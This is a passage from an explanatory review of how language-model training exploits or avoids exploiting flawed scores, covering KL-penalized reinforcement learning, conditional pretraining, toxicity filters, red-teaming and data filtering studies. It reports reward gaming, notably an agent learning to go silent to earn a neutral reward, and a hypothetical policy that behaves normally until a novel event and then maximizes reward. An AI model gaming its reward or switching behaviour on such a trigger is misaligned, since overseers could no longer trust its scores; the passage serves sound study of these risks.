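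The checkers in all these experiments compared answers with a known result or verified them exactly, so the experiments show how effectively each method raises a mostly reliable score, but not how much it would exploit a flawed one. A method that raises the score further has more opportunity to exploit errors in the score, but it may also find more genuine solutions.

### Matching a filtered distribution

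Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own samples while trying to keep the filter's target. The model writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks them automatically. The target was the starting model's distribution restricted to valid proofs, with their relative frequencies unchanged.

Even with a fixed target, the result depends on how training measures the distance to it. For the earlier target of 75% A and 25% B, a model that always answers A is only 0.29 nats away by KL(model‖target), which penalized reinforcement learning minimizes. This measure heavily penalizes a model for producing outputs the target excludes, but not for omitting some of the outputs the target includes. Imitation minimizes KL(target‖model), which is infinite for the same model because it never produces B.

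When a model cannot fit the target exactly, imitation tends to leave it giving some failing answers, while reinforcement learning tends to make it drop some successful ones. For example, a model that answers A 60% of the time, B 20% and the failing answer C 20% is only 0.22 nats from the target by imitation's measure, but infinitely far by reinforcement learning's.

Kruszewski and colleagues used a family of distances that range between imitation and reinforcement learning. Settings close to reinforcement learning gave the most reliable single attempts, while settings closer to imitation solved the most theorems within 256 attempts. Ordinary GRPO beat the starting model on a single attempt, but the starting model overtook it by 16 attempts. On one problem they examined, GRPO produced the same proof 16 times.

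Choosing between keeping the starting model's variety and following the filter strictly is harder with a safety classifier than with a proof checker. Keeping the variety preserves kind remarks that pass the filter, but following the filter less strictly also lets more flagged text through. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a concern if developers used the method to align models.

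### Why real training misses the optimum

Training can reinforce only the outputs it samples. In the first table, a penalty of 0.01 should raise the share of outputs scoring 0.99 from 0.1% to 34%. But Chaudhry's GRPO runs drew an average of 192 answers per problem, so an output with a fixed probability of 0.1% would appear at least once for only about 17% of problems. Poor exploration can therefore protect a model from rare errors in a proxy, but this protection could disappear with longer training.

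The formula also treats each prompt separately and doesn't cover prompts outside training, but a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training changes its behaviour on those prompts too. When Chaudhry trained a model by GRPO only on easy problems, its accuracy on hard ones rose from 29% to 41%. A way of cheating could spread in the same way, from prompts where it was common to prompts where the starting model almost never used it. The probability of cheating on those prompts would then rise by a factor that has little to do with how cheating scores on them.

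Finally, training usually stops before it converges. In the example with answers A and B, even a tiny penalty makes the 3:1 ratio optimal in the long run. But the reward is much stronger than the penalty at first, so the model can come to answer A almost every time long before the penalty brings B back. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use predictive models safely, likewise notes that penalized reinforcement learning approaches a Bayesian update as it converges.

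Many developers also leave out the penalty. Chaudhry set it to zero, and Kruszewski and colleagues did so by default. Their unpenalized runs had no unique optimum, so the choice among passing outputs depended on the training path. Korbak and colleagues point out that even with a penalty, the optimum may be a distribution the network cannot represent.

### Staying close to an imitator

A penalty for departing from the starting model is supposed to keep a model close to something trusted. In practice, the starting model only imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to the imitator may not keep a model close to the people it imitates.

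Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it has not seen enough data to rule it out. A model that always takes the action then has a KL divergence of only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person. Training the imitator on more data makes KL(person‖imitator) small, but neither that nor a small KL(model‖imitator) limits KL(model‖person).

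Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable pattern and gives more weight to those with short programs. In one such pattern, people behave normally until some new event and then pursue the reward as effectively as possible. Until the event happens, this pattern fits the data as well as normal behaviour. If describing it takes 10 extra bits of program, it keeps at least 1/1,024 of the imitator's probability, so a model can follow it while diverging from the imitator by at most 6.9 nats. More data rules out patterns triggered by events that have already happened, but there are always events that haven't happened yet, and the limit on a safe divergence rises extremely slowly.

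Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral served as both the student and the starting model for the teacher. They capped the agent's total divergence from the starting model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They did not use a fixed penalty per nat because a small penalty had no effect and a large one kept the agent from learning anything.

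With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Starting the silence used up much of the budget, but continuing it used little, because Mixtral predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. The agent with 10 nats also moved toward silence, but less successfully. A separate language model judged the untrained teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent in 85%.

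If an output becomes certain within a KL divergence of 10 nats from the starting model, that model must have given it a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly gives no answer in even one in 22,000 real conversations. In the experiment, the reward amplified a simple pattern that is more characteristic of the imitator than of people. This does not confirm the theorem, because neither Mixtral nor the agent comes close to the theorem's idealized systems.

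Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It would consider several plausible models of the person, give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and ask for help when these probabilities added up to little. If the true model of the person were among them, a system that stayed close to this imitator would be guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. But they have no practical way to build it, and a system that is too cautious might ask for help constantly.

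Filtering samples from an imitator has the same weakness. A developer who keeps the top thousandth of the outputs also moves up to 6.9 nats from the imitator's distribution, and could end up with only the action that no person would take. Filtering documents that people wrote avoids this problem at the selection stage, because the starting distribution is human text.

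## What did the 2023 experiments on pretraining with human feedback compare?

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared six objectives for training small language models from scratch on mostly human-written text. Five of the objectives used a score. The best of these five, conditional training, cut the average toxicity score of the model's text about thirteenfold. The researchers also argued that conditional training should exploit flaws in a score less than reinforcement learning does. They did not test this argument in their experiments, which included neither a model trained to maximize the score nor an independent measure of harm.

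### Three tasks and three scores

All the models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the amount that makes the best use of computing power at that size. The text came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a large open corpus, for two of the tasks and from 1.5 million Python files for the third.

| Task | Scorer | Misalignment score (lower is better) |
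|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text | Detoxify, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comment data | Probability that the text is toxic |
| Avoid personal information | Scrubadub, which combines pattern matching with a detector of names | Items found per character |
| Follow PEP8, the Python style guide | pycodestyle, an automatic style checker | Violations per character |

The reward R is the negative of the misalignment score. The researchers scored each sentence of a document separately because Detoxify was trained on short comments. They scored code line by line.

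The three proxies differ in how far they can diverge from their targets. A style checker is almost never wrong about the rules it checks, so a model has little to exploit if the target is only good style. Scrubadub counts any mention of a person, place or organization, so it penalizes even a sentence about Napoleon in Paris. Detoxify most resembles the toxicity classifiers discussed earlier, and veiled insults matter only in the toxicity task.

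### The six objectives

In the formulas below, x is a sentence or line of code, and π(x) is the probability the model assigns to x given the preceding text. Training maximizes the sum of these terms over the corpus.

| Objective | Term for each sentence | Role of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | ln π(x) | None |
| Filtering | ln π(x) if the document's average R is above a threshold t, otherwise 0 | Filter |
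| Conditional training | ln π(c, x), where c is "good" if R(x) ≥ t and "bad" otherwise | Label |
| Unlikelihood | ln π(x) if R(x) > t, otherwise α · Σ ln(1 − π(token)) | Switch between imitating and avoiding |
| Reward-weighted regression | exp(R(x)/β) · ln π(x) | Weight |
| Advantage-weighted regression | α · Σ exp((R(x) − V)/β) · ln π(token) − (1 − α) · Σ (V − R(x))² | Weight, relative to an expected reward V |

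With filtering, the model trains on the remaining documents several times to match the number of tokens used by the other methods, while conditional training uses all the documents. Earlier work had usually put one label on a whole document, but Korbak and colleagues got much better results by labelling each sentence. They left about 1% of sentences unlabelled so that the model would also learn from ordinary text. To generate text, they put the "good" label at the start, and in the toxicity and personal information tasks they prevented the model from generating either label after that.

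Unlikelihood training trains the model to imitate good sentences. For each token of a bad sentence, it maximizes ln(1 − π(token)), which is highest when the token's probability is zero. This term doesn't determine where the removed probability goes. It could go to harmless sentences from the corpus or to text that nobody would write. DPO has the same weakness.

Reward-weighted regression imitates every sentence, but high-reward sentences count for more. After a given prefix, the best possible model is

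Q(x) = P(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where P is the distribution of sentences in the corpus. This is the same formula as the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, except that the corpus replaces the starting model, so it too preserves the mix of good and bad at each score.

Advantage-weighted regression also trains the model to predict the reward. It then weights each token by how much better the sentence scored than predicted. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, Korbak (2024) notes that the original algorithm collects new data and updates its target each round. The pretraining corpus is fixed, so neither weighted method trains on text that the model wrote.

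### Scores and capabilities

To measure toxicity, the researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with Detoxify. The average score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. These are average probabilities, so 0.0141 does not mean that 1.4% of the samples were toxic. The worst samples also scored lower. Scores were still falling at the end of training in both the conditional training and filtering runs.

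The experiments measured capability mainly by the KL divergence from GPT-3 to the small model, estimated on text GPT-3 had written. For code, they used a 12-billion-parameter Codex model instead of GPT-3. This measure favours ordinary training, because GPT-3 was trained that way too. It can also penalize a model for avoiding toxic text that GPT-3 sometimes produces.

Of the methods that used the score, only conditional training was never beaten by another on both measures at once in any of the three tasks. Filtering was always best or second best at reducing the misalignment score, and it beat conditional training on Python style. However, it reduced capability more than any other method on personal information and Python style. Part of this loss may come from repetition, since a filter that keeps a quarter of the documents leaves about 0.8 billion tokens, and the model has to train on them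 four times.

The researchers also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. An untrained network of the same size averaged 53.4.

| Pretraining objective | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
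| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot but did little for the other two tasks. The model trained this way to be less toxic was also very poor at predicting the last word of a passage.

Conditional training made the samples somewhat less varied, but none of the methods caused the severe repetition that reinforcement learning can produce.

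### Why the weighted methods did badly

Both kinds of weighted regression reduced the misalignment score only slightly. The settings largely explain this. For toxicity, R lies between −1 and 0 and the researchers used β = 1, so the weight exp(R/β) lies between 0.37 and 1. The most toxic sentence in the corpus therefore still counts 37% as much as a perfectly harmless one. Even a model that matched the reward-weighted target exactly could not reduce average toxicity by more than a factor of 2.7, whereas conditional training reduced it by a factor of 13.

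The weights had even less effect for personal information, where reward-weighted regression used β = 10. A sentence with one detected item in every 20 characters would get a weight of 0.995, so this was almost ordinary training. Advantage-weighted regression used β = 0.1 on the same task, which gives that sentence 61% of the weight of a clean one with the same expected reward. But the model updates the expected reward after each token, so once the kind of sentence is clear from its first words, the advantage shrinks and the weight returns towards 1.

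The researchers chose β using both the misalignment score and the divergence from GPT-3, so stronger weights may have reduced capability too much. Batch size may also explain the low GLUE scores on toxicity. Both weighted methods used a batch size of 1,024 there, compared with 64 for the other objectives, so they made one-sixteenth as many weight updates for the same number of tokens. On personal information, where all the batch sizes were 64, the weighted methods did much better on GLUE.

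### Ten rounds of red-teaming

*Red-teaming* means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. Korbak and colleagues automated it with InstructGPT. They started with a pool of human-written prompts, had the target model complete each one 512 times, and scored each prompt by the average misalignment score of its completions. They drew four prompts from the pool, favouring those with higher scores, and asked InstructGPT for 20 more like them. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole procedure ten times per model and task.

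On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model scored much lower after ten rounds of attacks than the ordinary model did after one. The unlikelihood model resisted attack best on toxicity and worst on personal information. For every method that used the score, the attacks kept improving through the tenth round, so none of the models was close to secure.

These results are averages over the whole pool. The strongest individual attacks that the researchers list give a less favourable picture of conditional training.

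| Task | Strongest listed prompt, ordinary model | Strongest listed prompt, conditional model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On the personal information task, the prompts that worked best against the conditional model were lists of made-up email addresses, which the model presumably continued. The Python scores include the prompt itself, and the worst prompt was a line full of style violations, so the 0.71 may be a poor measure of the model's own behavior. Still, a "good" label at the start does not always outweigh a bad example right after it.

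The red-teaming also used the training scorer to decide which prompts had worked. A prompt that reliably produced veiled insults the scorer missed would have counted as a failure, and the search would have moved away from it.

### Feedback added late in training

Developers usually pretrain a model on everything and add feedback afterwards. To compare this with using feedback throughout pretraining, the researchers took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and switched them to the feedback objectives for the remaining tokens.

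On all three tasks, conditional training from the start did better than both schedules that introduced feedback later. On the personal information task, the final misalignment score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback only in the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback only in the last tenth. Red-teaming on this task took ten rounds to raise the score of the model trained with feedback throughout to the level that a late-feedback model reached after one round.

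The researchers suggest that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, though they say they have no strong evidence for this. The comparison changes both the amount of feedback and its timing, so a model might do just as well with the same amount of feedback later. The late models also had to learn two new labels, which made them noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the training that the last-tenth models had left.

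### The case for less exploitation

A forum post by the same researchers, also called *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, gives several reasons to expect conditional training to be safer than reinforcement learning, three of which concern exploitation of the score. The researchers present their broader conclusions as hypotheses, and the evidence from their experiments is rarely conclusive.

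Conditional training teaches the model what high-scoring text looks like so that it can produce such text on request, but it does not maximize a reward. No update favours one "good" output over another because it scored higher. If the model fits the data well, veiled insults and kind remarks that pass the threshold will appear in its output in the same ratio as in the corpus, as they would if the training data had been filtered.

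A second reason is that conditional training resembles quantilization, which samples from the top fraction of a trusted distribution. Once a sentence is good enough, a higher score brings no benefit. The comparison holds for the target distribution. A network trained on a limited number of "good" sentences only approximates that distribution, as Carey's quantilizers did.

The third reason is that the corpus is fixed, so the model cannot affect its own training data. A trick that earns a high score therefore cannot become more common from one batch to the next, as it can in reinforcement learning. This may be the strongest of the three reasons, because it holds even if the model fits the data badly. A weaker feedback loop remains if developers choose the next threshold based on the last model's scores.

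The post also argues that human text is a useful anchor, because people rarely write plans for a catastrophe and a model that predicts such text will rarely produce one. Korbak's thesis adds that developers can never be sure they have the right reward function, and that models can exploit adversarial examples in the one they have, so staying close to human text limits the harm from a mistake in the reward. Staying close to human text does not protect against errors already common in it, such as veiled insults.

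The researchers thought reinforcement learning would probably need less data than pretraining with feedback to produce a useful assistant, and they did not propose giving it up. They thought pretraining with feedback could reduce how much reinforcement learning developers need.

### How strong was the selection?

Korbak gave approximate thresholds in replies to comments on the forum post. The researchers labelled about the safest 5% of sentences "good" and the other 95% "bad", while filtering kept about the best 25% of documents. These figures allow a rough comparison with best-of-n.

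| | Share selected | Most that any kind of text can grow | KL from the corpus | Best-of-n with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, by document | 25% | 4 times | 1.4 nats | n ≈ 10 |
| "Good" label, by sentence | 5% | 20 times | 3.0 nats | n ≈ 53 |

The 5% figure comes from a discussion of toxic text and probably applies only to that task. For personal information and Python style, a sentence or line counted as good if the scorer detected no problems, and far more than 5% of lines in ordinary code must meet that standard.

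Selection of 3 nats is mild compared with the roughly 10 nats at which Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning typically began to over-optimize. The comparison is loose because one figure applies to sentences and the other to whole answers. Still, 3 nats may be too little to cause over-optimization, even with a score that would fail badly under stronger selection.

Selection can also compound, because on the Python task the model could write a new "good" label before every line. If 80% of lines were clean and independent of each other, about 1.2% of 20-line files would be entirely clean. Asking for 20 good lines in a row could then make some kinds of file up to 87 times as common.

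A sentence was labeled "good" only if Detoxify scored its toxicity below about 0.00056. Most of the sentences above that limit must have been harmless too, since the ordinary model, which imitates the whole corpus, averaged only 0.0141. At such low values, differences in score may reflect formality or subject matter more than harm. The model may therefore have learned to associate the label with a style that Detoxify scores as unusually safe, which would fit with the loss of variety.

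The conditional model's average score of 0.0011 is about twice 0.00056, the limit for a "good" sentence. If the model had conditioned perfectly and every sentence had carried the label, each would have scored below that limit. The comparison is inexact because the researchers scored whole samples instead of single sentences and gave the label only once, but it suggests that the model scored worse than its best training data. A maximizer would be expected to improve on that data.

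### What a shared scorer can't detect

The same scorers labelled the training data and scored the models' samples, so the experiments could not detect the gap between proxy and target that Gao and colleagues measured.

Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in the corpus is a veiled insult. If Detoxify gives veiled insults the same range of scores as other text, they make up 0.1% of the "good" sentences. If it scores them all among the safest 5%, they make up 2% of the "good" sentences. The average toxicity score would be equally low in both cases, because those insults all score below the limit. The thirteenfold improvement could therefore come from a model that produces far fewer insults of every kind, or from one that produces fewer open insults but 20 times as many veiled ones. The second possibility is extreme and probably far from the truth, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

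The improving score does not rule out over-optimization either, because a proxy score normally keeps rising while it is being over-optimized. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements as well as the reward model. GLUE scores and divergence from GPT-3 did not depend on the scorers, but they measure capability rather than harm.

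The Python task came closest to having an outside check, because HumanEval tests whether a model's code works, which is part of what developers want. Ordinary training did better on HumanEval than most of the methods that used the style score, including conditional training. Only filtering matched ordinary training, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Better style therefore came with somewhat less working code. This could be a small example of a proxy improving while the target gets worse, or an ordinary loss of capability unrelated to flaws in the style checker.

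The researchers chose t, α and β partly by the misalignment score of the models' samples. This gave the five feedback objectives an advantage over ordinary training, which has no such settings. Choosing among a few configurations can't explain a thirteenfold difference, but it may have affected the ranking of methods with similar scores.

### No method searched for high scores

The researchers tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, but left it out of the paper because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The forum post adds that supervised methods made for a fairer comparison. Both reasons are reasonable for a paper about which objective works best, but the omission means the paper can't show whether reinforcement learning exploits a score more than conditional training does. A weak result could also have hidden the problem, since a model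 that barely raises the score has had little opportunity to exploit it.

The two weighted methods, which the paper calls offline reinforcement learning, only change how much each existing sentence counts in training. Even with β close to zero, reward-weighted regression would imitate the highest-scoring sentences in the corpus, like a very strict filter. It would never reinforce new sentences that the model generated and Detoxify overrated. The experiments therefore didn't compare conditional training with reward maximization, and the poor results of the weighted methods are not evidence about the dangers of maximization.

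The small scale of the experiments is another limitation, because a 124-million-parameter model may be too weak to find subtle flaws in a classifier of the same size, whichever objective it trains on. When a reader of the forum post asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters, Korbak answered that the researchers weren't sure. In the thesis a year later, Korbak still described the strengths and biases of the different methods as "poorly understood".

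### An experiment that would have tested the claim

A direct test would combine this pretraining set-up with Gao and colleagues' gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxy because a small network can't capture everything about a much larger one, just as it can't capture everything about human preferences.

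1. Have a large classifier or a panel of readers label some tens of thousands of sentences, and train a small proxy classifier on those labels.
2. Score the corpus with the proxy alone. Train one model by ordinary likelihood, and others by filtering and conditional training with the best 50%, 25%, 5% and 1% selected.
3. Starting from the ordinary model, raise the proxy score by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty, and save the model at regular intervals.
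4. Apply both the proxy and the gold measure to individual samples from every model. Compare how many samples with the same proxy score are bad by the gold measure.

If the researchers' argument is right, conditional training should keep the share of bad text at each proxy score about the same as in the corpus, and reinforcement learning should raise it. If the share is the same under both methods, any difference in safety comes only from how far each method raises the proxy score. Comparing only average gold scores would not distinguish these two explanations, because a method can look safe by optimizing less.

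The test would require judging only about 1,100 samples from each model in the relevant range of proxy scores. That would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with 2% bad samples in that range from one with 4%. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples per model.

Part of the work needs no new training. Korbak's code repository for *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* links to the trained models for every objective and task. Anyone could sample from the two toxicity models and have people check the text carefully for veiled insults. If they also found a thirteenfold drop, Detoxify's errors would not have mattered much at this level of selection. But none of the released models was trained by reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't show which method exploits a score more.

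Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues came close to making the missing comparison in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026). They continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included a lot of unsafe material. An 8-billion-parameter judge compared possible continuations of each passage, including some the model had just written. One version of the method trained the model only to imitate the best continuation, while another used online DPO, which also made the worst continuation less likely. A separate 120-billion-parameter model scored safety at 76.9 for the starting model, 85.0 for the imitating version and 91.1 for the online DPO version.

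The method closer to maximization therefore did better on a judge that was not used in its training. This counts against the idea that optimizing a model's own outputs quickly makes a safety score unreliable, but it doesn't refute the 2023 argument. Online DPO chose from 16 of the model's own continuations plus the original text, while the imitating version had only two or three candidates, so the strength of selection also differed. Both judges were also given the same question about safety, so they may make the same mistakes.

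Tan and colleagues also found a failure that a safety score alone would have missed. When they trained the model on its own continuations without a judge, its output collapsed into safe but meaningless strings of words and symbols. They detected this by measuring quality separately. On ordinary passages, the collapsed model's text won only 2% of comparisons with the starting model's.

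## What errors does a flawed score pass on when it only filters or labels pretraining data?

When developers use a score only to filter, the trained model inherits the classifier's mistakes in roughly the same proportions. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 2% of them harmful. The classifier misses 20% of the open abuse and 75% of the veiled insults, close to Perspective's miss rates for the two kinds of hate in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues. It also flags 20% of harmless documents in a minority dialect and 5% of other harmless documents.

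| Kind of document | In the corpus | Flagged | Kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | 15,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 1.5% | 0.32% |
| Veiled insults | 5,000 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 0.5% | 0.40% |
| Harmless, minority dialect | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1.0% | 0.85% |
| Other harmless text | 970,000 | 48,500 | 921,500 | 97% | 98.4% |

The filter cuts harmful text from 2% of the corpus to 0.72%, but about four in five of the documents it discards are harmless. Veiled insults remain almost as common as before, so their share of the harmful text rises from a quarter to more than half. The classifier's overall miss rate of 34% doesn't show that it misses veiled insults more often than other harms, which is a reason to build separate detectors for separate harms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering out sexual and other "not safe for work" content and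 scrubbing personal data, and it reports plans to build such detectors for later models.

The filter keeps 94% of the corpus, so it can't make any kind of text more than 1.07 times as common. Even if the classifier missed every veiled insult, their share would rise only from 0.50% to 0.53%. A filter that kept 22% of the corpus could make them 4.5 times as common.

If developers label the documents instead of discarding them, a model that fits the data well will produce veiled insults in 0.40% of the documents it writes when asked for "good" text. The model still trains on the flagged documents, so it trains on more text in the dialect than it would after filtering. But it also learns to associate the dialect with "bad", because harmless documents in the dialect carry that label four times as often as other harmless documents.

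This association could affect the search that Maini and colleagues use to avoid continuations likely to lead to a warning tag. If only one of two equally harmless continuations is in the dialect, the search will tend to drop it.

### Toxicity filters in 2021

In an early test of filtering, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, DeepMind researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 that kept only documents below a given Perspective score. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and the researchers counted how often Perspective scored at least one of them above 0.5. They also measured the models' loss (the average of −ln p per token, so lower is better) on C4 documents with low and high toxicity scores.

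| Documents kept | Toxic continuation of a harmless prompt | Toxic continuation of a toxic prompt | Loss on low-scoring text | Loss on high-scoring text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Score up to 0.2 (85%) | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Score up to 0.1 (57%) | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Score up to 0.05 (22%) | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Because Perspective had both filtered the data and scored the results, the researchers also asked people to rate 300 samples per setting. Average human ratings mostly improved along with Perspective's scores, so the filter reduced toxicity as people judged it. This is some evidence against a hidden increase in veiled insults, but it is limited because the researchers chose extra samples with high toxicity scores and their definition of toxicity left out subtler harms such as stereotypes.

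Perspective's scores became less informative as toxicity fell. Among samples it scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After strong detoxification, most of the samples that Perspective rated as likely to be toxic were false alarms. Of the most heavily filtered model's samples that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

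Bad outputs became rarer at a given high toxicity score, which is the opposite of what adversarial pressure would produce. But this means a developer who kept lowering the score would mostly be removing harmless text, and the drop in score would overstate the progress.

The filter also made the models worse at predicting harmless text, and it affected some kinds of text more than others. With the strictest threshold, loss on C4 as a whole was about as high as for a model a third the size trained on unfiltered data. Filtering raised loss more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, although the unfiltered model was already worse at African American English. It also raised loss more on text about female actors than on text about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well.

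Loss can understate this kind of damage. Suppose selection makes every 100-token text about some group one-tenth as likely and changes nothing else. The total loss on each of these texts rises by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. That is only 0.023 nats per token, about 1% of the model's normal loss, but the model now writes about the group a tenth as often. The DeepMind researchers proved a general bound of this form for filtering a model's outputs and warned that a small difference in loss does not show that a model is unbiased.

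The dialect error also distorted the evaluation. After the strictest filtering, Perspective flagged a continuation as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters found similar, low levels of toxicity for both dialects, though they rated only 100 samples of each.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same problem with other methods. They detoxified GPT-2 in four ways, by fine-tuning it on non-toxic comments, by returning the least toxic of ten outputs, and by two techniques that steer the model towards non-toxic text during generation. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. One steering technique multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority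 identities. With the other, the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on equivalent White-aligned tweets rose from about 3 to almost 400 at the strongest setting.

Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2. Every detoxified model was more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in African American English. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the technique closest to a data filter, was the only one that did not reduce fluency.

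None of these techniques filtered a pretraining corpus, so the effects may differ in size there, but their cause, bias in the classifier's training data, still applies. Some of that bias comes from annotators' errors about dialect. Xu and colleagues also point out that many abusive comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the mention of minorities as a sign of toxicity.

### Safe documents and safe models

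A filter can fail even if the classifier makes no mistakes, because a model pretrained only on harmless documents can still be harmful. Maini and colleagues found evidence of this when they pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of data. They gave each model the same safety training, fine-tuned it on school maths problems, and then measured how often it complied with harmful requests. Before the fine-tuning, all the models complied with almost none of the requests, but fine-tuning can undo safety training that looked successful.

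| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only the documents with the safest score | 43.8% |
| The safest documents and rewritten versions of moderately unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags in unsafe documents | About 8% |

The harmful requests came from public benchmarks such as HarmBench and AdvBench, so the test was independent of the classifier used to score the training data. Maini and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did worse because it had never seen unsafe patterns and had not learned how to respond to them. Even a perfect classifier would not have removed the problem they describe. However, the five-point difference between the two models could partly be chance.

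The larger gains came from rewriting and tagging the flagged documents. A language model rewrote moderately unsafe text to explain its dangers and turned the worst text into refusals and moral lessons. Adding the warning tags only during fine-tuning left the success rate at about 30%. If the classifier scores a harmful document as safe, the developers don't rewrite or tag it, and the model being trained learns from the original text.

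### Removing hazardous knowledge

Filtering seems to work better when developers want a model not to know something. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep 6.9-billion-parameter models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from research papers on the subject, then removed every document that contained at least two of them.

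The blocklist was deliberately set to remove too much rather than too little. It caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The test set contained many ordinary biology papers, so these rates do not apply to the whole web. The blocklist removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the final stage of training and restored about half of them.

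O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test written by experts. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% right, so they focused on questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. On these, the unfiltered model got 43% right and the most strictly filtered one got 35%; guessing would get 25%. When models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The strictest filter lowered general knowledge scores by less than one percentage point.

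The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with only the best existing post-training safeguards. But they could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

A knowledge test is a better check than the filter's own score, but this test was not fully independent of the filter. The blocklist came from a collection that included the papers the experts had used to write the questions, so the filter might remove the answers to these questions more thoroughly than it removes dangerous biology in general.

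O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering succeeded in their experiment but not in Maini and colleagues'. A technical fact appears in only a few documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't reconstruct it. A tendency such as being rude or complying with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from text that no filter would flag. If this is right, a 2% miss rate may be low enough to suppress a fact, while even a perfect filter may not suppress a tendency. This hypothesis fits both results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

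### Removing or adding text about AI

A model might also pick up its idea of how AI systems behave from its training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in what it contained about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, replacing 9.3% of the pretraining documents. For two others, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly.

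They then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI, and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Article questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
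| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Models that got the good examples did about equally well whether or not the researchers had also removed the other text about AI, so the blocklist's errors can't have mattered much in that case.

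Surprisingly, after further training that included ordinary safety data, the model pretrained on documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. This fits Maini and colleagues' result with the safest documents. But when other versions of the experiment added the bad examples only late in pretraining, the model remained more misaligned than the unfiltered one.

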